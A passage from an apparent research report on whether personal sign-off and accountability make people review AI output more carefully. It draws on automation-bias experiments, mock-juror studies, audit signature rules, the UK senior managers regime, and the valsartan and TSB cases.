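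The study is weak evidence that organisations should cultivate a feeling of responsibility instead of imposing rules, because the experimenters did not assign the feeling at random. Careful pilots may check more and also describe themselves as accountable, without either causing the other. With so few pilots, the study could also have missed a moderate effect of imposed accountability.

Another possibility is that the pilots already had so much at stake in their jobs that an interview with a researcher added little. Students start with almost no responsibility for a simulated aircraft, so adding a little could change their behaviour. If this explanation is right, putting a name on a release will have the most effect on reviewers who now approve changes anonymously or as part of a large group, and the least on experienced professionals who already expect to answer for their work.

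The pilots also tended to "remember" cues that had never appeared but would have fitted their decision. A signatory may therefore sincerely believe that they checked something when they did not. Questioning reviewers about their approvals is still useful, but their answers need to be checked against the change itself.

Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were just as likely as individuals to miss what the automation missed and to follow its wrong instructions. This is some support for giving one person the job, since adding a colleague did not make the crews more vigilant.

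Later experiments are small. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 students a simulated combat task and an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Wilkins reports that accountability reduced their errors. In his own experiment, 40 people shared resources with an AI agent in a game. Half expected an interview, and half believed that nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed in how much they shared and in their scores, but the accountable players did not rate themselves significantly better prepared to justify their decisions. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, by León, Chiou and Wilkins, describes an experiment of the same design and size. Both papers concern cooperation with an agent, which is a different task from catching its mistakes.

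### Checking the output of modern AI

Recent experiments have mostly replaced the interview with a written explanation or a cash bonus. Written explanations showed the clearest benefit. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) studied students in a data science course who had drafted a short research proposal. GPT-4.1 gave each student eight suggestions for improving the proposal, four of which the researchers had designed to be bad. One of these four cited an invented theory with fictitious references, and another misread what the results would mean. All 129 students in the main comparison had to accept or reject each suggestion, and about half also had to write a brief reason each time.

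Students who gave reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for the others. They accepted sound suggestions about as often as the others (86% against 81%, a difference that could easily be chance), so they had not become more suspicious of everything. The share who accepted all eight fell from 31% to 16%, though this result was not quite statistically significant.

The students were anonymous, so nobody could have held them accountable for what they wrote. Requiring a reason can apparently improve review even when the reviewer faces no consequences. Many of the reasons were vague, however. Students who accepted a flawed suggestion most often wrote something like "worth adding". Those who rejected the faulty inference had usually spotted the error, but many who rejected an irrelevant data source only called it unnecessary.

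Money has had less effect. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Half could win a £0.75 bonus by being among the most accurate 10%. The offer did not improve accuracy. It was a small incentive, worth about 7.5 pence to an average worker on top of a £1.95 fee, and workers may have thought they had no chance of winning.

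The difficulty of finding the errors may explain the result better than the size of the prize does. Workers caught 82% of mistyped numbers but only 31% of errors that required understanding the accounting rules. Time spent on the task barely correlated with accuracy. This fits the economic model's prediction about faults that a reviewer cannot find.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) also found no significant gain from paying for accuracy among people who checked the facts in AI-written text. Without AI help, they were right 68.9% of the time with a bonus and 67.3% without one. With one form of AI help, which made more difference to accuracy than the bonus did, they were right 72.4% of the time with a bonus and 73.3% without one.

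Beck and colleagues also required half of the workers to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. These workers marked fewer figures as wrong than those who could simply move on. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Tao and colleagues' students had to explain acceptances as well as rejections, so agreeing with the AI saved them less effort. A release form that requires reasons only when the reviewer refuses would push reviewers towards signing.

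### Paying people to think for themselves

One experiment did find a benefit from money, but only when the researchers targeted it. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from a person who can accept an AI's answer or work out their own. Let *h* be the person's chance of being right when working alone and *m* the AI's chance. Effort costs the person *c*, a right answer earns *R* and a wrong one costs *K*. Someone who cares only about the expected payoff will accept the AI's answer whenever

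*m* ≥ *h* − *c* / (*R* + *K*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that effort costs 1 penny, a right answer earns 6 pence and a wrong one costs 4 pence. The last term is then 0.1, so a person who would be right 80% of the time accepts the answer of an AI that is right only 70% of the time. The person does this because the extra accuracy is not worth the effort, not because of bias or misinformation.

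Raising the penalty from 4 to 94 pence cuts the gap from ten percentage points to one. This illustrates the argument for severe personal liability, but it assumes that every wrong answer is detected. If only one in ten is detected and the rest earn the usual reward, the gap returns to ten points.

The researchers instead proposed a bonus for people who work out the right answer themselves. A bonus of *c*/*h*, or 1.25 pence in the example, removes the gap. They tested the idea on 180 people who had five minutes to classify 30 distorted images. The AI did better than people on ten images, people did better on another ten, and the two were about equal on the rest. One group earned £0.06 for each right answer, however they reached it. A second earned £0.03 for each right answer, plus another £0.03 if they solved the image themselves. A third earned £0.03 for each right answer, plus £0.06 for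 correctly solving an image where the AI had low confidence.

The targeted bonus reduced overreliance and improved the combined performance of human and AI. With the flat bonus, some participants pursued the extra payment at the expense of accuracy. This fits the student flight experiment, in which accountability helped only when students were accountable for the right thing. But targeting depends on the AI's confidence being low when it is likely to be wrong. If an AI system assigns high confidence to a faulty change, the scheme discourages the reviewer from checking it.

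Researchers do not yet appear to have run the most relevant experiment, which would give programmers AI-made code with planted faults and vary what they are held accountable for. The closest evidence is an opinion survey in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025). Respondents expected humans to keep reviewing AI-made code so that somebody remains accountable, and described a need to "review the AI review".

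### Which mistakes jurors punish

A signatory's caution depends on which mistakes they expect others to punish. Mock-juror studies offer some evidence on this, although they come from medicine. In a 2025 NEJM AI study, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The descriptions differed in whether the hospital also used AI and, if so, whether the AI had found the problem.

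According to the AI vendor AZmed, 72.9% of participants held the radiologist liable for missing the brain bleed when the AI had flagged it, compared with 50.0% when the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein said that missing something an AI correctly finds could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI involved.

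This supports the theoretical prediction that disagreeing with an AI can be the riskier choice. If the jurors' percentages matched a radiologist's real chances of a penalty, then by the earlier formula a radiologist in the brain-bleed case should follow the AI unless at least 59% sure that it was wrong. The bias disappears when jurors know how often the AI raises false alarms. When jurors were told that half of its alerts were false, only 48.8% held the radiologist liable for overruling it, which lowers the threshold to about 49%. A company that wanted its signatories to feel free to overrule an AI reviewer could record and publish that reviewer's error rates.

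For AI-made code, the pattern would give a signatory good reason to deal with every warning from an automated reviewer, but much less reason to search for faults the reviewer did not flag. Missing a fault that the reviewer also missed looks forgivable. Automation bias makes these errors of omission more likely, and a signatory could expect the mildest treatment for them.

Jurors also took the review procedure into account. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a study in which Bernstein's team presented nearly 300 mock jurors with another missed brain bleed. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after reviewing the scan once, but only 53% did so after two reviews. The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion both times. Two reviews may well be safer than one, but a hospital could also schedule a cursory second review to help its legal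 defence. AJMC (2026) notes that the study did not establish whether a second reading protects the doctor when the AI also misses the abnormality.

A signatory who follows an AI's advice may not be able to shift much blame to it. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people judged decision-makers who had followed advice to act selfishly. They assigned slightly less responsibility to an AI adviser (an average score of 35.74) than to a human one (37.79).

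Mock jurors read a short description and don't see a victim. They also judge only cases that reach a verdict, and most errors never do. An AI's warning leaves a written record that could make a lawsuit more likely, so the real disadvantage of overruling a correct AI may be larger than these percentages.

### The claim about signing first

A signatory rule might work even without penalties if signing in itself made people more honest. A well-known paper, *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient and decreases dishonest self-reports in comparison to signing at the end* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012), seemed to support something like this. It reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed a declaration at the top. One of its experiments used the mileage that customers reported to a car insurer. Some government agencies adopted the idea.

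The original team and two other researchers then tried to replicate the finding. In *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (2020), they reported five variations with 4,559 participants and a close replication of one of the original experiments with 1,235. Signing first had no effect on honesty in any of them. In August 2021 the research blog Data Colada published strong evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper the following month.

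The dispute was about where people should sign, so the failed replication does not prove that signing has no benefit. But it removes the best-known evidence that a small change to a form can make people behave better. Reviewers normally sign at the end of their work, and moving the signature to the start would be a poor substitute for giving them a reason to examine what they are signing.

### From an interview to a licence

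Tao and colleagues assigned students at random, so the fall in bad acceptances must come from having to write reasons. Natural experiments with real careers at stake seldom isolate a cause as clearly as laboratory studies do. But the size of a laboratory effect is a poor guide to how much a fine would change behavior.

Faults are much more common in the laboratory than in practice. Half of the suggestions in Tao and colleagues' experiment were bad, as were four of the seven figures on which Beck and colleagues scored their workers. If one change in fifty is faulty, a code reviewer can go for days without finding a fault and may stop expecting to. Most of the experiments also last an hour or less, and Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability persist.

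The choice of participants may also exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, whereas all four of the others used experts on tasks from their own field. The survey suggests that much of the bias could come from having no incentive to check, which would strengthen the case for personal liability. But the experts also knew more, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of incentives from that of skill.

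Unlike real signatories, volunteers also cannot refuse the whole batch, buy insurance, ask their employer for an indemnity or resign, and they do not have months to learn what sort of file satisfies an investigator. The economic model predicts that heavy penalties will lead people to respond in these ways, so an experiment that rules these responses out will make accountability look better than it is.

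The fine a signatory risks is far more severe than the interview a participant in an experiment faces, but also far less certain. Participants expect to be questioned that same afternoon, while a signatory may reasonably expect never to be questioned. The random audits described earlier would resemble the experiments more closely if reviewers knew that any questions would come the same day.

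## What happened when names and signatures were made compulsory

Lawmakers have several times required auditors and bankers to put their own names on work that used to carry their firm's name. If the work improved after such a change, but the work of similar people not covered by the law did not, the requirement is a plausible cause.

### Audit partners in the UK

Every listed company pays an outside accounting firm to check its accounts once a year. One partner at the firm leads the audit, and junior staff do most of the checking. Like someone who approves an AI-made change, the partner could not redo all the work they sign for.

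UK audit partners used to sign the audit report with the firm's name only. The Companies Act made them sign their own names for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. Carcello and Li (2013) compared audits of the same companies before and after the change, and also compared UK companies with matched companies in the US and with others elsewhere in Europe.

Researchers cannot observe audit quality directly, because a bad audit leaves errors undetected. They instead look for signs of poor auditing in the published accounts, especially abnormal accruals. An accrual records income or a cost before any cash moves, as when a company ships goods in December and expects payment in March. Managers estimate many accruals, so unusually large ones can be a sign that managers are manipulating profit and that the auditor let them.

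Two common signs of manipulation declined after the signature rule. Abnormal accruals fell, and fewer companies only just met an earnings target. More audit reports contained reservations about the accounts. Audit fees also rose, which could mean that partners did more work or only that they charged more for the risk.

Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019, *What's in a Name?*) quote the UK effect on accruals as 0.041, or about 4% of a company's assets. This is surprisingly large for a change in the name at the bottom of a report. The financial crisis could also explain it, since auditors had good reason to be stricter anyway when the rule came in. Comparing UK companies with the foreign ones corrects for this only if the crisis affected both groups and their auditors in the same way.

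Later studies of the UK rule had similar results. *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information* (Liu, 2017) found that analysts who forecast companies' profits had better information after the rule, partly because audits had improved. An earlier dissertation, *Economic Consequences of Implementing the Engagement Partner Signature Requirement in the UK* (2016), reports smaller forecast errors for both 2008 to 2010 and 2004 to 2014, and the result held against a control sample. But forecasts may also have improved because profits are easier to predict once a crisis has passed.

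### The same signature in the Netherlands

The UK signature rule implemented an EU requirement that the Netherlands had adopted earlier. Dutch partners had no tradition of signing in their own names, so the change should have been at least as noticeable there as in the UK. *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner signature mandate* (Blay, Notbohm and colleagues, 2014) compared several measures of Dutch audit quality before and after the change. It used the UK as a control group because the UK had a similar legal and accounting environment but did not adopt signatures at the same time. It detected no substantial change in audit quality.

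The Netherlands has few listed companies, so a study there could easily miss a modest improvement, though an effect as large as the one in the UK would have been harder to miss.

### A name on a separate form in the US

In 2009 the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), proposed that audit partners personally sign audit reports. It argued that "the act of signing itself" would make partners feel more accountable. A council of institutional investors supported the idea. The large accounting firms replied that their partners already felt accountable, and that the main effect would be more lawsuits against them and higher fees.

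The PCAOB softened its plan twice. In 2011 it suggested that partners keep signing the firm's name and that the report name them in a separate sentence. The final rule moved the partner's name from the report to a form that the firm files up to 35 days later. The accounting firms then worried much less about liability. The rule has applied to audit reports issued since 31 January 2017.

Cunningham and colleagues, including one of the two researchers behind the UK study, examined the first year. They began by comparing each company with itself a year earlier. Abnormal accruals and the estimated risk of a misstatement had fallen and fees had risen, but auditors also seemed more likely to give a wrong opinion on a company's internal controls. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, made a similar comparison and reported higher audit quality,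 higher fees and faster audits.

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of a rule from that of other events that year, so Cunningham and colleagues added control groups. One was large companies that had already named their audit partner at the annual shareholders' meeting and said so on their websites. If naming improves audits, these companies should have gained less from the new rule than the rest. Another was companies whose auditors reported in the seven months before the rule took effect.

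Most of the apparent improvement disappeared. On eight of nine measures of audit quality, companies newly affected by the rule did not change significantly more than the control groups. On the ninth, they became quicker to record bad news in their accounts. One such result in nine could be chance, though it appeared against both control groups. Audit fees rose by about 4% compared with companies that had already named their partner, but not compared with the other control group.

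The data were good enough to rule out a large effect, at least on accruals, which a study that finds "no significant change" cannot always do. Compared with the companies that had named their partner early, the plausible range for the change in accruals ran from a fall of 1.9% of assets to a rise of 1.4%. Even a 1.9% fall would be less than half the improvement found in the UK.

The rule may have helped in riskier audits, since accruals improved at companies with weak internal controls or a high risk of being sued. But the researchers tested eleven characteristics of companies and auditors on several measures, and with that many tests, a few will look significant by chance. They also had only one year of data. Corrections to published accounts would have been a better measure than accruals, but companies typically announce a correction more than two years after the start of the period it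 covers.

### Why the audit studies disagree

One explanation is that signing the report has an effect, while being named on a form few people read does not. The investors' council predicted this before the US rule took effect. But Dutch partners had to sign the report itself, and little changed.

Another possible explanation is that US partners had little room to become more accountable, because they already faced lawsuits, inspections and personal sanctions from the PCAOB. The UK bans class-action suits, and auditors there are less likely to be sued. The airline pilots in Mosier and Skitka's study also had a lot to lose already, and they did not respond to extra accountability either. But this does not explain the Dutch result, because Blay and colleagues chose the UK as their control group for its legal similarity to the Netherlands.

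The third possibility is that the UK rule had a smaller effect than the study suggests, and that the crisis explains some of the rest. This explanation fits all three countries best. It also fits the US result, where an improvement in the simple comparison mostly vanished once the researchers added control groups. However, the UK study did have control groups, so the argument is far from conclusive.

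If the UK effect is real, heavier personal liability probably doesn't explain it, because UK partners had relatively little to fear from the courts. They did gain a public reputation to protect. That would be encouraging for anyone who wants to name reviewers without fining them.

Naming the partner responsible for an audit may also weaken the other partners' checks on that partner's work. When only the firm's name is on a report, all the partners share the damage from a bad audit and have a reason to check one another's work. *What's in a Name? Reputation and Monitoring in the Audit Market* argues that once the report names one partner, the others have less to lose and may check less. It suggests remedies including outside monitoring and higher fees, which give the other partners more of a financial stake. In a software team, colleagues who used to glance at each other's approvals may likewise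 stop once every change has a named owner.

The rise in UK fees also matters because an audit firm can charge the client when its partners spend longer on an audit. A salaried programmer with fifty changes to review can't charge anyone for extra time, so a signature rule that worked by getting auditors to spend more hours might have no effect on the programmer's reviews.

### Chief executives who certify the accounts

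Auditors check accounts that a company's executives have prepared, and in the US the executives sign too. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after Enron and WorldCom collapsed. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of every listed company to personally certify each annual and quarterly report.

They state that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false or misleading statement, and that the figures fairly present the company's finances. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls. They must say that they have evaluated those controls and told the auditors about serious weaknesses and about any fraud by managers or by staff who work on the controls.

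A separate section makes false certification a crime. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. If the false certification is wilful, the maximums are $5 million and twenty years. These penalties are much heavier than those an audit partner, a Qualified Person or a UK senior manager would normally face.

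No chief executive can personally check the accounts of a large company, so in many companies the head of each division certifies its figures to the finance chief, and may ask the managers below to do the same. QPs at different factories give one another similar confirmations. Certifying figures this way can direct questions to the people who know the answers. It also gives the chief executive signed assurances, which will be useful evidence if the figures turn out to be false.

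That evidence matters because the criminal offence depends on what the executive knew. Richard Scrushy, who had run the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification. Five former HealthSouth finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in its accounting fraud. Scrushy said his subordinates had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count. Prosecutors have seldom brought the charge since. The securities regulator brings civil cases over false certifications more often, usually alongside other charges.

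A law of this kind punishes people who sign a statement they know to be false. It would be hard to convict a reviewer who signs without reading, because someone who has not opened a file does not know that it contains a fault. The reasonable-steps test for UK senior managers is better suited to nominal review because it covers what a person should have known.

The effect of the certificates is also very hard to measure. The same Act created the PCAOB, restricted the consulting work that auditors may do for their clients, and required reports on internal controls. Listed companies had to adapt to all of this within a few years. Any of these changes, or the memory of Enron, could explain better accounts after 2002. The PCAOB nevertheless cited the executives' certificates in 2009 as a reason to expect partners' signatures to work.

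### What UK senior managers say about themselves

The UK regime for senior managers began for banks in March 2016. Most of the evidence on its effects comes from asking the people it covers.

The largest study is the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), based partly on a survey of banks and insurers. Of those who replied, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had meaningfully improved the industry's behaviour. Nearly all firms also said they had built the regime into their ordinary practices to some degree.

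The PRA itself called for caution because it was asking firms that it regulates, and few executives will tell their supervisor that its flagship reform has made no difference to them. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the sample covered less than 10% of the institutions concerned. That is a smaller problem, because 120 well-chosen firms can represent 1,500 quite accurately.

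UK Finance, the banks' trade association, had less power over the people it asked. Its *SMCR evolution and reform* (2019) draws on the views of almost 60 senior managers at more than 25 institutions. Mondaq reports that the association saw a real change in senior managers' attitudes to risk but less sign of one among the staff below them. According to UK Finance's *SMCR – where are we three years on?*, some respondents thought the regime had made firms concentrate on recording decisions instead of looking at their culture as a whole.

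*Accountability in UK Financial Services*, by Hickman and Brener, reports similarly mixed accounts from interviews with industry insiders. Some said that managers took decisions more conscientiously and documented them more clearly. Others described managers who "lawyer up", avoid risks and keep records mainly to cover themselves.

Both accounts may be true of the same manager. Someone who must be able to justify a decision later has reason both to think about it and to write a defensive memo, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of two competing tasks would suggest. Interviews can show that managers do both, but not which takes more of their time.

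Interviewees generally thought the regime had had little effect on recruitment, although critics had commonly predicted that good candidates would refuse senior jobs or demand "danger money". Firms that responded to a later government consultation were more concerned, and several said the regime put off candidates from abroad, particularly from the US. Under the model of an overloaded signatory, some people will refuse the job when the penalty is heavy, but the executives interviewed seem to have judged their own risk to be small.

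### What the regulator could count

The PRA's evaluation also contains some figures that do not depend on managers' opinions of themselves, and they are much less impressive.

Firms must tell the regulator when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such notices about senior managers, or about one a year for every 2,200 of the roughly 7,850 senior posts. The PRA thought the number looked modest. Either senior managers behaved very well or firms rarely reported them. In interviews for the FCA's own review, firms often could not explain what a breach would look like in their business (McKee, Whittaker and Ogston, 2019), and such firms are unlikely to report many breaches.

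A second measure is how often firms cut the bonuses of people responsible for incidents. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 incidents that led to such cuts. But the rules on cutting bonuses are older than the regime, and the PRA could not confirm that the regime had any additional effect.

The most favourable figure comes from an annual survey of bank employees by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body. The share who agreed that senior leaders in their organisation take responsibility, especially when things go wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. Employees have less reason than their bosses to praise the regime, so this is better evidence than the PRA's survey. However, the survey results start in the year the regime began, so there is no earlier figure to compare them with. The mix of banks also changed over time, and there is no comparison with employees elsewhere.

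The regime applied to banks from 2016, to insurers in full from the end of 2018 and to most other financial firms from a year later. Researchers could therefore have checked whether complaints, losses or rule breaches fell in banks before they fell in firms that joined later. The PRA did not make this comparison, and its evaluation left out the firms that only the FCA regulates, which were the last to join.

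### How rarely anyone is punished

*Rumblings over UK review of 'bad apples' regime* reported that for six years the only person punished under the regime was Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, who had tried to identify a whistleblower. By the time of that report, the FCA had opened 53 investigations. Staley paid a £642,000 fine in 2018 and lost £500,000 of his bonus. Hickman, in *Reforming Bank Culture*, considers the penalty inadequate because it was a fraction of his yearly pay.

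Penalties for careless oversight are rarer still. The PRA's £118,808 fine on the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank was only the third concluded case against a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules, and the second about whether the manager had taken reasonable steps, according to JD Supra's *Former chief executive of bank fined*. The earlier reasonable-steps case was the TSB fine. Staley's second case, which reached a tribunal in 2025, was about a misleading letter to the FCA. Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* describes a trend of cases against managers who withheld information from regulators. Those cases are about dishonesty or silence, so a manager who ran a poor review process but was open with the regulator would not face one.

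Linklaters' *How likely is it that any given SMF holder is under FCA investigation* puts the number of open cases at about 0.02% of senior manager posts, or one in 5,000. If every one of these cases ended in a £500,000 fine, the expected fine would be £100 per post. That alone gives a senior manager little reason to spend more time on validation reports, though senior managers also fear the investigation itself and the end of their careers.

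The FCA may be investigating more senior managers. Ashurst counts seven among the 45 individuals it began to investigate between November 2024 and July 2025, a sharp increase. Latham & Watkins' *Impactful Deterrence and Doing the Right Thing* (2026) reports that six of the 23 cases opened in the second half of 2025 concerned only individuals. However, AML Intelligence puts such cases at fewer than 1% of new ones, so the trend is uncertain. Latham & Watkins also say the industry is still waiting for a case that clarifies what the duty of responsibility requires.

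In June 2026 the FCA proposed rule changes that would allow higher fines on individuals, after tribunals reduced several of its penalties, including Staley's (Umesh, 2026, *FCA seeks stronger powers to raise fines on individuals*). In the earlier model of a reviewer, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of being caught. When the chance of being caught is this small, even a much larger fine leaves the expected penalty low.

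Regulators say that the regime has worked better as a deterrent than as a source of fines. This is a reasonable defence, but an absence of cases can mean either that everybody obeys the rule or that nobody enforces it, and we can't tell which without a measure of conduct.

### The certificate that became a formality

The annual certificates of fitness for influential staff below the senior managers are the regime's closest equivalent to signing in large numbers, and they have worked badly. In the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), which summarises 58 consultation responses, large firms describe making thousands of individual assessments a year. Several respondents said the certificate had become a formality that added little to what firms already recorded.

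The government concluded that, after ten years, several of the statutory requirements were not improving governance or conduct. It will repeal the annual certificate and the detailed duties to report breaches and train staff, and it aims to halve the regime's burden on firms. In October 2026 the regulators proposed ending certification for about 139,000 people, which would save an estimated £229.9 million a year, or around £1,650 a person (EconoTimes, *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People*, 2026).

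Most of the respondents were firms that pay these costs, or their trade associations, so they had an interest in calling the certificates useless. But a minority thought certification kept up a sense of responsibility among staff below the top. No respondent is reported to have measured conduct. Even so, a manager who must certify hundreds of colleagues every year, nearly all of them fit, is in the same position as a reviewer with fifty mostly sound changes, and is unlikely to look hard at each colleague.

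The government is keeping the part of the regime that names executives, though it plans to let firms appoint some of them without the regulators' prior approval.

### Which features go with a measured effect

| Rule | Where the name appears | What the person risks | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK audit signature, 2009 | On the audit report | Reputation and discipline; lawsuits less likely than in the US | Fewer abnormal accruals; higher fees |
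| Dutch audit signature | On the audit report | Much as in the UK | No substantial change |
| US audit partner naming, 2017 | On a separate form | Sanctions and lawsuits, as before the rule | None on eight of nine quality measures |
| US executives' certificates, 2002 | In the company's public reports | Up to twenty years in prison, if they knew | Nobody can separate it from the rest of the Act |
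| UK senior managers, 2016 | In a statement held by the firm and its regulators | A fine or ban, very rarely imposed | None shown on conduct |

The UK and US audit rules differ in how visible the partner's name is, and partners in the two countries already faced different levels of legal risk. Either difference could explain the different results. The Dutch result counts against both explanations, because Dutch partners also signed the report itself and worked in a legal environment similar to the UK's. Nobody can isolate the effect of the rule with the heaviest penalty in the table. The size of a penalty is also a poor guide to how much people fear it, because the chance of receiving it differs so much between the rules.

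Authority over the work cannot explain the differences, because everyone in the table has it. An audit partner can order more tests or refuse to give a clean report, and an executive can hire or dismiss staff. No country in the table required people without such authority to be named or to sign, so these cases are no basis for predicting what would happen to a code reviewer who must sign but has no say over the deadline.

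Five rules are too few to support a pattern. They differ in country, decade, profession and method of study as well as in the features that matter here, and only one has a clear measured benefit. Still, the audit studies justify expecting less than the PCAOB did at first. The favourable ones either cover the UK in the years around a financial crisis or, like the US study by Burke and colleagues, lack a control group. The Dutch study and the US study with control groups found little or no benefit.

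Software companies could get better evidence than legislators have had. A company with forty teams could require named sign-off in twenty of them, chosen at random, plant the same faults in the changes that all forty review, and count how many each group finds. The company would have an answer in months and, unlike the accountants, would measure the review itself.

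## Case records of signatories who relied on others or signed at speed

After a serious failure, investigators can question the people who signed, read their correspondence and establish what they looked at before signing. Studies of whole professions, such as those of audit partners, can only infer this from results. In the valsartan contamination and TSB's computer migration, the signatories relied on assurances from suppliers. In US mortgage foreclosures and at the health insurer Cigna, employees signed so many documents that they could not have read them.

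### Valsartan

The Chinese company Zhejiang Huahai made the active ingredient in valsartan, a common medicine for high blood pressure, and sold it to other companies, which turned it into tablets. In November 2011 Huahai approved a new process to raise output and cut costs. According to *Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical* (2018), a warning letter from the FDA, the US medicines regulator, the company did not properly assess whether the change could create impurities that damage DNA.

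The process created NDMA, a probable human carcinogen. It used azide, a reactive compound, and destroyed the leftover azide with nitrite. The European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report* (2019) explains that a solvent called dimethylformamide can break down into dimethylamine, which reacts with nitrite to form NDMA.

A Qualified Person (QP) had to certify every batch of tablets made in the EU. QPs also sign a separate declaration that the maker of the active ingredient follows good manufacturing practice, normally based on an audit. QPs certified tablets containing NDMA for about six years. They could consult audit reports and laboratory results, but the required tests did not include one for NDMA.

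The risk to each patient was low. The European Medicines Agency's *Sartan medicines* (2019) estimates 22 extra cancers over the lifetimes of 100,000 people who took the highest dose from this supplier every day for six years.

A QP working from the batch file could not have found the NDMA. People with much better access to the factory missed it too. In a June 2020 report on lessons learnt, summarised in *Nitrosamine Impurities In Medicines* (Unger, 2020), European regulators mainly blamed the ingredient makers for designing their processes poorly and not knowing enough about how their own substances had been developed. But inspectors did not routinely examine development studies, and the companies selling the tablets often lacked the knowledge to judge the chemistry. "Everyone failed", says Philippe André, an independent auditor, in Reuters' *Toxin at heart of drug recall shows holes in medical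 safety net*. He had inspected two Huahai facilities and found no critical problems.

However, Huahai had tested trial batches for leftover solvents in 2012 using chromatograms, charts on which each substance appears as a peak, and these had at least one unidentified peak about where NDMA would appear. The company told FDA inspectors that it had taken such a peak for noise. In June 2018 a customer complained about an unknown peak in the same kind of test, and the peak proved to be NDMA. Novartis told Reuters that its generics arm, Sandoz, had found NDMA during intensive testing before it expanded its purchases of valsartan, but it would not name the manufacturer.

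An ordinary test could therefore reveal the impurity, provided somebody asked what the test had detected. It is less clear whether anyone should have predicted the impurity from the chemistry. Teasdale's *Sartan Case Study* (2019) points out that Huahai's patent mentioned sodium nitrite. But Pharmaceutical Technology's *Nitrosamine Impurities in Medicinal Products* reports that the documentation for active ingredients seldom showed the nitrite, and that manufacturers sometimes added it as a minor change. According to Citeline's *US FDA Warning Letter Hits Huahai For Failure To Prevent Valsartan Contamination*, the FDA's letter faulted Huahai for not realising that its product was contaminated, although the agency's leaders had earlier suggested otherwise.

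It seems unreasonable to expect a QP to have predicted NDMA. A QP could have asked whether anyone had assessed the 2011 change for new impurities, since Annex 16 makes QPs responsible for ensuring that somebody evaluates such changes. Nobody had done so adequately. But a QP could have asked only if the supplier had disclosed the change, and would then have had to recognise a poor assessment.

Better audits might have helped, but the tablet companies did not fully control them. In the European Medicines Agency's *Overview of comments received on recommendations in report on lessons learnt* (2020), a trade association for makers of non-prescription medicines complains that ingredient manufacturers resist two-day audits, withhold documents and make several customers audit together. It says some charge a fee, such as £5,000, for site access, or turn away customers who buy too little. The association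 also argued that a company selling a medicine "needs to be able to rely fully" on its supplier when the ingredient has its own approved file or certificate. A QP's signature adds little to the supplier's own assurances if customers have to rely on a supplier they cannot inspect properly.

Companies continued to rely on their suppliers after the scandal. When the European Medicines Agency reviewed candesartan, a related medicine, many marketing authorisation holders submitted information from their manufacturers instead of their own risk assessments. The contaminated tablets were also hard to trace. O'Donnell (2019) reports in *Incident Management* that companies could not readily tell regulators which batches of medicine contained which batches of the ingredient.

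Regulators imposed the penalties on companies. The FDA blocked imports from the factory in September 2018, and European authorities recalled medicines and suspended certificates for several ingredient makers. The European reviews cover companies and regulators but do not examine what individual QPs did. Regulators wanted the QP's declaration about ingredient makers to become more reliable, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *Tackling Serious Impurities* (2020). The European Medicines Agency's *Nitrosamine impurities in human medicines* (2025) states that they had addressed most of the report's recommendations by April 2025.

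In the earlier model of reviewer effort, NDMA was close to a fault that a signatory cannot find however long they read. A heavier penalty would have given QPs a reason to refuse imported ingredients they did not understand, and doing so would have blocked a great many sound medicines.

### TSB's computer migration

In April 2018 TSB, a UK bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved from Lloyds's computers to a new platform. SABIS, the computing arm of TSB's Spanish parent company, designed, built and tested the platform and would also run it, using 85 subcontractors. Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was the senior manager responsible for the bank's relationship with SABIS. He had run SABIS's Spanish company before he joined TSB in 2015.

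The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) sets out what Abarca relied on. On 4 April 2018 SABIS asked its four most critical subcontractors to confirm that they were ready. Three had replied by the next day, when SABIS wrote to Abarca that some tests were unfinished but that it felt "comfortable" they would give no cause for concern. The fourth replied on 10 April, the day the board met to decide whether to give up its fallback option. All but one of the confirmations mentioned unfinished tasks or tests.

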